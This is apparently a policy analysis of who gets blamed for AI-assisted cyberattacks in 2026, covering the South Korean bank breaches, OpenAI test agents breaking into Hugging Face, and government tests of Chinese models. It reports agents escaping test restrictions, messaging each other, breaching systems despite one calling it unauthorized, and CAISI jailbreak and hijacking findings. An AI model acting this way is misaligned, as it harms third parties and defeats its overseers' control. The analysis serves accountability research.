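Hackers broke into dozens of South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026, and at least one of the hackers used an AI agent. Nobody could say which model the agents had used in the attack on Taiwan's government, but in South Korea the American security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's own files. Most of the evidence pointed to China. The agent framework and the main model were Chinese, the attacker probably spoke Chinese, and the main server was in Hong Kong. In the terms of the hospital case, China may have been A, C and D at once. South Korea therefore had more reason than most victims to blame the model's home state.

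### The breaches and the fall in deposits

KB Kookmin Bank noticed the attacker on 27 September but mistook the activity for routine abnormal traffic and only blocked the IP address. Two days later the attacker came back through an address in Vietnam, according to 오 (2026), in *[해킹 도미노] ② 10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*. The first breaches became public on 30 September. On 1 October Shinhan Bank disclosed that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. The next day KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers, and Hana Bank reported 89.

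The totals grew as more firms checked their systems. Regulators knew of seven affected firms on 4 October. Ten days later they counted 16, with about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 breaches and about 473,000 exposed records, according to 도 (2026) in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*. In mid-October regulators had seen no sign that account numbers had leaked. By November they had seen signs of this, though the passwords apparently had not leaked. Thieves had also taken about 1 billion won, roughly $750,000, from pooled accounts at a few small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment companies and online lenders.

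The November totals cover every breach that financial firms reported after 30 September, and 오 cautions that a single attacker or AI tool cannot account for all of them. On 4 October, Park Sang-won, head of the country's Financial Security Institute, said that the attacks on banks came from nearly identical internet addresses, while those on savings banks came from somewhat different ones. The methods were similar, but he would not conclude that one group was responsible, according to 도 (2026), in *금융사 해킹 사고 "AI 활용 추정⋯은행권 공격 IP 거의 동일" [종합]*. The evidence therefore doesn't support attributing all 473,000 records to the attacker CrowdStrike found, let alone to that attacker's choice of model.

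Some customers may have moved their money after the breaches. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest banks from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, a drop of about 3%, or $15 billion (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Fixed-term deposits, which had risen for five months, also fell, by 2.7 trillion won. But bank balances also move for ordinary reasons around the end of a quarter, and Park gives no figures for the same days in other years. Two of the five banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, had not reported any leak, so the breaches may explain only part of the fall.

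### How the attackers got in

The attackers targeted services around the core banking networks rather than the networks themselves. Regulators reportedly sorted the early breaches into three types. Some services let anyone look up loan applications without verifying their identity. Some systems for bank staff did not properly check which phone was connecting, or had unpatched flaws. On some websites, hackers used a known flaw to install malicious code and then stole log files containing customer data.

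A skilled person could have exploited any of these weaknesses without AI, but an agent can look for them at many firms at once. CrowdStrike thought the case showed how AI tools let a single attacker break into several organisations in a short time. If the attacks on banks came from nearly identical addresses, a warning from KB Kookmin on 27 September about its early sighting could have led other banks to search for the same visitor. Regulators now plan a system for passing such information to the whole industry, with a trial in December.

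### The attacker's tools by country of origin

ARTEX is an agent framework for penetration testing. The user sets a target, and ARTEX uses a language model to look for weaknesses, plan a way in and run the commands. It has no model of its own, but users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in 2026. In September it won a Chinese contest for agents that attack and defend computer systems, according to 정 (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*.

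*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike traced the attacks it examined to one internet address. The server there was running ARTEX and had a folder open to the public. The folder contained a document with instructions in Chinese for a model on how to carry out a penetration test, along with the address of a second server, in Hong Kong. That server had more open folders, with ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike took it to be the attacker's main base.

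| Component | What the attacker used it for | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Finding weaknesses and breaking in | China |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Main model behind ARTEX | China |
| GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI | Extra model, in Claude Code sessions | China |
| Grok 4.6 | Extra model, in Claude Code sessions | United States |
| Claude Code | Running those sessions | United States |
| Main server | Storing settings and session records | Hong Kong |
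| Other internet addresses | Mostly hiding the attacker's location | At least 12 countries, including the United States and Japan |

The role of Anthropic's model is less clear. Claude Code, Anthropic's program, normally sends requests to Claude, but users can set it up to use another company's model. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code sessions. It also reports, as Coker does, that the attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. Anthropic could have noticed this if Claude answered, but may have seen nothing if the request went to GLM or Grok.

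The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's findings establish which model ARTEX mainly used, but apparently not whose computers the model ran on. DeepSeek could have spotted a customer probing Korean banks only if ARTEX sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, as the operator in Zhuhai did. Anyone who wanted to blame DeepSeek for more than publishing a capable model would first have to establish whether ARTEX used that service.

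The attack is also limited as evidence about DeepSeek, because the attacker could have connected ARTEX to an American model and would have found the same loan service with no identity check. DeepSeek may have been cheaper or refused less often, but no one has published a comparison of how the models performed on these banks.

### A suspect in Guangdong

CrowdStrike did not link the attacks to any group it knew, but it judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its two reasons, quoted in AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), were that the attacker used a tool developed in China and that there were prompts in Chinese. The questions about selling data fit the financial motive.

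ARTEX is probably a better clue to the attacker's language than Qwen was in the Lamehug case, because it was new and its control panel had a Chinese title. But it was not rare. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reports that hundreds of servers around the world were seen running it. The Chinese prompts are stronger evidence, unless the attacker copied them from someone else, but they would show only that the attacker knew Chinese. Many Chinese speakers live outside China, and very few of those in China hack for the government.

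The link to a particular person comes from a CV. In one Claude Code session, the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology and was in Maoming, a city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker, but they are inconsistent. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) notes in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the researcher 19. People also exaggerate in CVs, and a criminal might want one for an invented person. A man who answered the phone at a number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

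The details could still be genuine. The attacker left folders open to anyone and asked a chatbot where to sell what they had stolen, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to frame someone in Maoming. According to 김 (2026), in *경찰 "금융기관 해킹 수사 매일 진척"…중국인 공격자설도 추적*, the police treated CrowdStrike's information as one lead and were also considering whether an organised group was behind the attacks. They had found 28 internet addresses by then, most of which the attacker had used as cover, and warned that an address alone does not show where somebody is.

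South Korea also often suspects North Korea of hacking. Microsoft reported on 29 October that three of eight North Korean groups had made AI part of their routine work. One had produced more than 100 bait documents aimed at South Koreans in August and September. But 오 reports no evidence connecting these groups to the ARTEX breaches.

On 9 October the police expanded their team from 28 to 43 people and said they were working with other countries, which they did not name, to block the attack servers (서, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*). On 23 October a new agency for serious crimes declined to take over the case, citing the progress the police had made and their cooperation with agencies abroad (장, 2026, *‘금융권 해킹’ 도로 경찰로… 수사권 혼선 현실화?*). The police promised that day to pursue the suspect to the end, so they had evidently not caught anyone. They do not appear to have announced an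 arrest or any cooperation with China since.

### Whom South Korean officials blamed

President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs AI agents had taken part in some of the attacks, and that people without special skills could now hack easily with AI. He promised staff and money to limit the damage. In the remarks that Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, he described a danger from AI in general and named no country.

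Two days later Lee Eog-weon, chair of the Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, told parliament that the authorities' own response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". He wanted banks to use more AI to defend themselves, and the government was considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones so that they could use AI services for this.

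The regulators were harder on the firms. On 14 October the commission announced that it had reviewed 555 of them and found security deficiencies at 130, or 23.4%. Some had not installed the latest security updates, some had no round-the-clock monitoring, and some ran systems their manufacturers no longer supported. Shin Jin-chang, the commission's secretary general, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements despite repeated warnings, including some given after a large leak at Lotte Card in 2025.

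This figure is good evidence of poor security across the industry, but weaker evidence about the breaches. The commission did not say how many of the 16 firms then known to be victims were among the 130. If deficient firms were no more likely to be breached than the rest, the number would be about four, since that is 23.4% of 16. A count of 12 would mean they were far more likely to be breached. The regulators' three types of breach are better evidence that the firms were at fault, because they describe how the attackers got in.

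Parliament also questioned the banks. On 8 October, before the commission announced its findings, a parliamentary committee agreed to summon the heads of the five largest banks. All five appeared on 19 October, their first time together at a hearing of this kind since 2022, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*. The heads of KB Kookmin and Shinhan apologised. Hana's head promised to compensate customers in full for any losses, although the bank had not confirmed any. Woori's head said his bank faced about 200 hacking attempts a day and had been lucky to escape this time. A ruling-party lawmaker also brought up KB Kookmin's mistake of 27 September.

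By November the criticism was leading to rules. The commission ordered about 580 firms to inspect every system that outsiders can reach. It also plans to order firms to repair serious flaws they have neglected, and to fine those that do not comply. *全 금융권 덮친 ‘해킹 쇼크’… 한 달 새 37곳 털려* (구, 2026) reports a warning that executives would be held responsible for serious negligence or a complacent response.

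### The replies from China

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. The developer announced that there would be no more public versions or support because people had misused the tool, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). In the statement, the developer opposed illegal use and denied responsibility for it, but did not explicitly mention the South Korean banks.

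Under Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control, this is partly right. The developer chose none of the targets and, even after withdrawing ARTEX, could not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. But the developer did choose to publish a program that automates break-ins, which security testers can use legitimately and thieves can use to steal. ARTEX is closer in purpose to the tools of the NSA and NSO than DeepSeek's model is, so its developer would find it harder than DeepSeek to argue against being held responsible.

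The developer relied on written warnings, which a thief can ignore. ARTEX's GitHub page said that the tool was for personal learning, code research and local checks, and that nobody should use it to test real systems online. That fits poorly with the developer's stated aim of helping companies test their security, since the systems companies most need to test are online. 정 reports that the guidelines gained a ban on intrusion and data theft after news of the breaches. A technical check, such as making users prove that they own a system before ARTEX attacks it, would have been harder to ignore, though users could have removed it because the code was public.

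The Chinese government said very little about the case. At a press briefing on 8 October, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that the ministry was not familiar with it and that China always opposes and combats hacking. The answer may have been true, since CrowdStrike had published its report only hours earlier. It was also convenient, because a state's due diligence obligations depend on what it knows. If South Korean police sent Beijing the address of the Hong Kong server and the details from the CV, China could no longer say that it was unfamiliar with the case, and it would have a server to shut down and a suspect to question, both within its reach.

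### Why Seoul did not blame Beijing or the AI companies

The South Korean government does not appear to have publicly held Beijing, DeepSeek or any American company responsible for the breaches. Officials talked about AI, the attacker and the banks. They did not accuse China of lax regulation, although many of the tools were Chinese and that charge would have needed less proof than an accusation of hacking.

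Seoul probably held back from accusing China partly because it had little evidence. If CrowdStrike is right that the attacker was a private thief, the break-ins were not an act of the Chinese state under the legal tests described earlier. An accusation would also have been awkward to retract if the suspect had turned out to be a 19-year-old in another country. And if the suspect is in Maoming, only China can make the arrest, which gives Seoul a reason to avoid offending Beijing.

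Another reason may be that the commission can inspect a Korean bank, fine it and threaten its chief executive, but has no such power over DeepSeek or Autumn-27. Members of the US Congress likewise questioned Anthropic rather than the Chinese hackers who had used Claude. Blaming the party that officials have power over is sometimes unfair, but here the banks could help by closing the unprotected loan services within days. Nothing that China or DeepSeek did in October could have recalled the copies of ARTEX already in use.

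South Korean developers' heavy use of Chinese models might also have contributed to the silence. But no official is known to have given this as a reason, and the weak evidence is enough to explain the silence without it.

The American companies escaped blame as well. If a tool's origin were enough to blame its home country, South Korea could have complained to the United States about Grok and Claude Code. The day President Lee spoke, an OpenAI executive was apologising to Australia's parliament because OpenAI's agents had hacked a health database there. The Korean case was different because a customer, or perhaps just somebody with a copy, had misused products made by several companies.

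### The "Chinese AI tool"

The press was quicker than the government to bring up China. On 6 October the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had used a Chinese AI tool against South Korean banks, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 repeated the description in its Korean headline, *한국 금융사 해킹에 중국 AI 도구 악용…WSJ “취약점 점검용이 공격용으로* (2026). Smalley wrote of a "Chinese cybersecurity tool" the same day.

At that point investigators had publicly identified only one of the attacker's tools, ARTEX, which had a Chinese developer. Some of the servers used in the attacks displayed the title of its control panel in Chinese. The reporters could not have mentioned DeepSeek, GLM or Grok, because CrowdStrike did not publish its findings until the next day. So the description was based on the ARTEX framework, not on any model, and it described ARTEX accurately.

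CrowdStrike's report showed a more mixed picture, but *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단* (한, 2026) still referred to a Chinese-made AI tool on 10 October. That description is defensible, since the attackers seem to have used ARTEX and DeepSeek for most of the work of breaking in, but it leaves out the American components. If someone had found the Claude Code records before the ARTEX control panel, the first headlines might have referred to an "American AI tool". That description would have been just as incomplete, since it too would have been accurate about only one component.

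ARTEX was one engineer's project, but a reader who sees "Chinese AI tool" may think of DeepSeek or of something the Chinese government supplied. The distinction matters outside South Korea too, because a US House report has used the case.

Within two days, the word "Chinese" had shifted from describing the tool to describing the attacker. Coker's headline refers to a "Chinese hacker", although the article says only that the attacker was suspected of being based in China. The headline of 김 (2026), *금융권 해킹범, 中 광둥성 거주 26세 男 추정*, describes the hacker as a presumed 26-year-old man living in Guangdong and does not mention the conflicting birth date.

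CrowdStrike gave two reasons for thinking that the attacker spoke Chinese, and one was that the attacker's tool, ARTEX, is Chinese. Anyone who cites the attacker's nationality and the tool's origin as separate evidence against China is counting the tool's origin twice.

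## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model repository. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had built the agents and was running them in a test that was not meant as an attack. The South Korean police had only the attacker's tools, but in this case the attacker identified itself. The models' weights were not public, so the case shows who is blamed when one company does all the jobs that unrelated parties do with an open-weight model.

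### A test that became a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used the ExploitGym benchmark, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's first account (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse, to see the most they could do, and had tried to keep them off the internet.

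OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got around the restrictions, left messages for one another and pooled their work. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and took a limited amount of private data. Most of them already had the hidden answers by then. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

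OpenAI says that "no human directed" these actions. No human chose the victim, but OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and asked the agents to hack. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued, while a few others declined to take part.

### One company in almost every role

OpenAI trained the models, lowered their safeguards, set the task and controlled the computers. In the hospital case, strangers in four countries filled these roles. OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but their weights stayed on the company's machines, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. A few outsiders were involved without knowing it. For example, the agents got into four accounts on other online services and used one to relay traffic.

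Despite all this control, OpenAI did not know what was happening. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. Yet in late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

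If responsibility follows control, OpenAI's responsibility for this attack is unusually clear. It could have prevented the attack at several points, and once it understood what was happening, it ended the attack for good by stopping the test runs, then deactivating and encrypting the prototype. A developer that has published a model can deactivate only its own copy.

### Whom the victim and the governments held responsible

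Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After it found out, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was not yet clear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

American officials scrutinized OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act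 that cites the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit, rather than Hugging Face. It sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

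Abroad, the European Union has done the most. Its AI Office first looked at documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was included because Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

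The EU may not have the power to punish AI companies for incidents like this one. Its AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, the company with the most control over a dangerous model could be exempt because it had not yet released the model.

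No state appears to have publicly held the United States responsible. This alone is weak evidence, because attacker and victim were both American and no foreign government had been wronged. Cases with victims outside the United States are a better test. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent the Commission an account of the incident and that the two were in regular contact. The Commission treated the incident as a matter for its powers over AI providers rather than a dispute with the US government. In the Australian health database case, too, it was an OpenAI executive who apologised to parliament.

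An obvious explanation for this restraint is that OpenAI had admitted what happened, it sells its products in Europe, and the Commission can fine it. None of that would be true of an anonymous operator. European governments might also have been less patient with Beijing if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, but there is no comparable Chinese case to check this against.

A legal claim against the United States would have been weak anyway. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that any official asked for the test, let alone the attack. Due diligence depends on what the state knew, and OpenAI's staff, not the government, saw the early signs in May. The government now knows that this kind of accident can happen, so a foreign victim of the next one would have a somewhat stronger claim.

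The result would be different if a government laboratory had run the same test. The laboratory would be a state organ, and a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their orders. The Articles on state responsibility also do not generally require intent, although particular rules may. The excuse that nobody told the models to attack would therefore be weaker for a government than it sounds. State responsibility would be harder to establish if a private contractor had run the test, because a state that ordered a hacking test has not ordered a break-in at a foreign company.

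### The UN panel's brief

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts set up by the UN General Assembly, made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

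The panel did not blame the United States. It pointed out that failures of this kind can cross borders, and suggested that AI safety may now be a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. Its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

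Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, and so sidelined corporate liability in favour of a technical mystery. OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism, since the missing monitoring and the warning signs in May show failures of management. But the two explanations are compatible, because the agents pursued something OpenAI had not asked for while poorly supervised. The poor supervision is enough to decide who should answer for the breach. The agents' misalignment matters more for judging how likely the same thing is to happen at a more careful company.

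### The argument over GLM-5.2

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its record of more than 17,000 events from the attack with leading AI models, which it accessed through commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands and the services could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the record from leaving its systems.

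*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented the break-in as proof of the value of openness. One expert in the article, Chen Jing, said that the incident exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. That remark, from a commentator rather than a minister, may be the nearest that anyone came to blaming the United States. Another expert, Liu Dian, said that China and the United States needed cooperation far more than confrontation. The article also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who opposed politicising technology, but he was responding to an American accusation that a Chinese company had copied one of Anthropic's models, not to the break-in.

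Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state television, makes a similar case in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, arguing that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries must cooperate on the risks. The headline overstates the case. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with analysing the record of the attack, not with stopping it, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

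Supporters of tighter controls on Chinese models can draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. A model that will work through attack commands for Hugging Face may well do the same for a criminal, and when it runs on private computers, no company can tell which of them is using it. The bank hacker in South Korea later used GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same developer.

Neither lesson has much to do with China. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could run it privately and because it did not refuse. An American open-weight model might have done as well, but Hugging Face does not report having tried one. Crediting China for this makes the same mistake as blaming it for Lamehug, since Zhipu AI published the model and others decided how to use it.

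### The same break-in with downloaded weights

From 16 to 21 July, Hugging Face could not rule out that the attacker had used an open-weight model. Someone could have downloaded a model as capable as OpenAI's prototype, removed its safeguards and set it the same puzzles on servers rented with a stolen credit card. The agent could then have got stuck, looked for the solutions and broken into Hugging Face, and the operator could have read about it in the news and said nothing.

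| Party | Could it explain? | Could it stop the agent? | Could it be made to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Only if the police find them | Yes, but nobody knows whom to ask | Only if found and solvent |
| Compute host | Yes, from payment records and perhaps the agent's files | Yes, on its own servers | Perhaps, if it ignored warnings |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, but nothing about this run | No | Perhaps, if the release was negligent |
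| Modifier, if someone else removed the safeguards | What it changed | No | Perhaps, if traceable and negligent |
| Home state | What checks it required before release | Only if the servers are on its territory | Only if it broke a duty of its own |
| Hugging Face | What happened on its own systems | Yes, by shutting the agent out | It bears the loss if nobody else does |

Using an open-weight model would make the least difference to stopping the immediate attack, since Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out without OpenAI's help. Stopping the agent itself would be harder. After 13 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to their developer's internal network and kept going until an alert exposed them on 19 July. An abandoned agent could keep looking for other targets until its hosting provider noticed or the payments failed. If it got access to another computer, it might also set up a second copy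 of itself there by downloading the weights, without having to steal them.

In a claim for damages, the California law would deny the developer and the hobbyists one defense, since it covers anyone who developed or modified the AI, but losing that defense would not mean they had done anything wrong. The nonprofit's case against OpenAI rests on the company having both developed and deployed the models, and a developer that only published weights has not deployed them.

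With the operator missing, people may look for someone else to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm involving AI. About a third (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation, blame moved to the victim or the user. None of the cases involved a foreign country, so the experiment cannot show that people would blame a model's country of origin. It suggests that blame for an AI does not automatically pass to the company that deployed it, and that Hugging Face, as the victim, might be given some of the blame because its systems had flaws.

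The reason for the break-in would have been the hardest thing to establish. Delangue could believe that there was no malicious intent because OpenAI came forward, described the test and had a record of the agents' reasoning. Without that, investigators would have been left with stolen credentials, copied data and traffic relayed through someone else's account, which could also point to spying. The developer's engineers could perhaps have confirmed which model it was, but not what the operator had asked it to do. If the victim had been a Taiwanese ministry and the model Chinese, people would probably have considered an accident last.

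## Government bans, tests and reports on Chinese models, 2025–2026

Neither Ukraine nor South Korea publicly blamed China for supplying a model that attackers used. But several governments had started restricting Chinese AI in January 2025, before either attack. They objected that it sent data to China, gave censored answers or copied American work, and that companies might come to depend on it. In 2026, American officials began to stress that anyone can download a Chinese model that is good at hacking and remove its safeguards, a complaint closer to the hospital case.

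### Which complaints depend on where the model runs

DeepSeek's app sends whatever users type to DeepSeek, which stores it in China. If people run the weights on their own computers, DeepSeek receives nothing unless other software on the machine sends it data. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a provider's computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This setup doesn't require Alibaba to see messages from Airbnb's guests.

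Running a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model avoids only some of its censorship. The copy is free of any filter that DeepSeek applies to answers on its own service, but DeepSeek also trained its models to avoid or slant certain answers, and that training is in the weights. Users can change this by retraining the model, as the American search company Perplexity did in early 2025 to make a DeepSeek model discuss subjects that Beijing censors.

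| Complaint | On the developer's own app or service | On the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Censored answers | Applies | Mostly applies, until someone retrains the model |
| Distillation from American models | Applies | Applies, since it concerns how the developer trained the model |
| Dependence | Strong: the developer can cut users off | Weaker: existing copies keep working |
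| Hidden flaws | Applies | Applies |
| Hacking ability with removable safeguards | Weaker: the developer can block users | Strong: the developer can block nobody |

The first five complaints mostly concern harm to a model's own users or to its developer's competitors. E's hospital was neither a user nor a competitor. It had never chosen a Chinese model, so a rule against using one would not have protected it.

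### The first restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. That month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's answers about what it collected inadequate. Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and Australia barred it from government devices in early February. Later that month, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended. It found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to another Chinese company without users' consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

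Suspending an app is a sensible remedy for a problem with the app's data, but the suspension did not affect the model's weights, which a South Korean company could have kept using throughout.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. According to HSToday, the committee complained about data and censorship, and also found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which was well placed to notice someone copying its models' answers but was also DeepSeek's competitor. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* reports that the committee suggested prohibiting federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese models. The ban would cover even models that an agency runs on its own servers, where the complaint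 about data doesn't apply.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau issued a broader warning in November 2025. It tested five Chinese AI apps, including DeepSeek, against 15 indicators of how they handled personal data. Alibaba's app failed 11 and DeepSeek's failed eight. The bureau also found that the models repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and could, in some circumstances, write code for cyberattacks. The finding about attack code is also relevant to people who download the models, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison to non-Chinese models, since hackers had used Claude, an American model, for much of an attack two months earlier.

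### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

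The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

The security results were worse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to be hijacked, which means following instructions that someone has hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login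 details.

Of CAISI's findings, the one on hijacking gives the strongest grounds for blaming a developer. It would also complicate the hospital case. Suppose an honest accountant in C set up an agent to sort invoices, and a hidden instruction in one of them made it attack the hospital. The accountant would be the operator but would not have chosen the attack. Whoever wrote the hidden instruction would be chiefly to blame, but E could reasonably ask why the developer had published a model that was so easy to hijack.

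The jailbreaking result is less useful for assessing the risk from deliberate criminals. A criminal with the weights can train the refusals away, so he doesn't need a jailbreaking prompt. He could do the same to gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, and a jailbreaking test doesn't measure how easy that is. The 94% figure is more useful to a company that wants to offer an unmodified model to the public.

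Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret. "Four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 40% against 10%. R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and GPT-5 and gpt-oss in August, so DeepSeek had less time to respond to known attacks. The figures also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, CNAS (2026) still wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are" 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, although CAISI had already tested the newer-generation DeepSeek V4 Pro.

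CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be right, but other laboratories would have to repeat them before a foreign government could safely use them to accuse China.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

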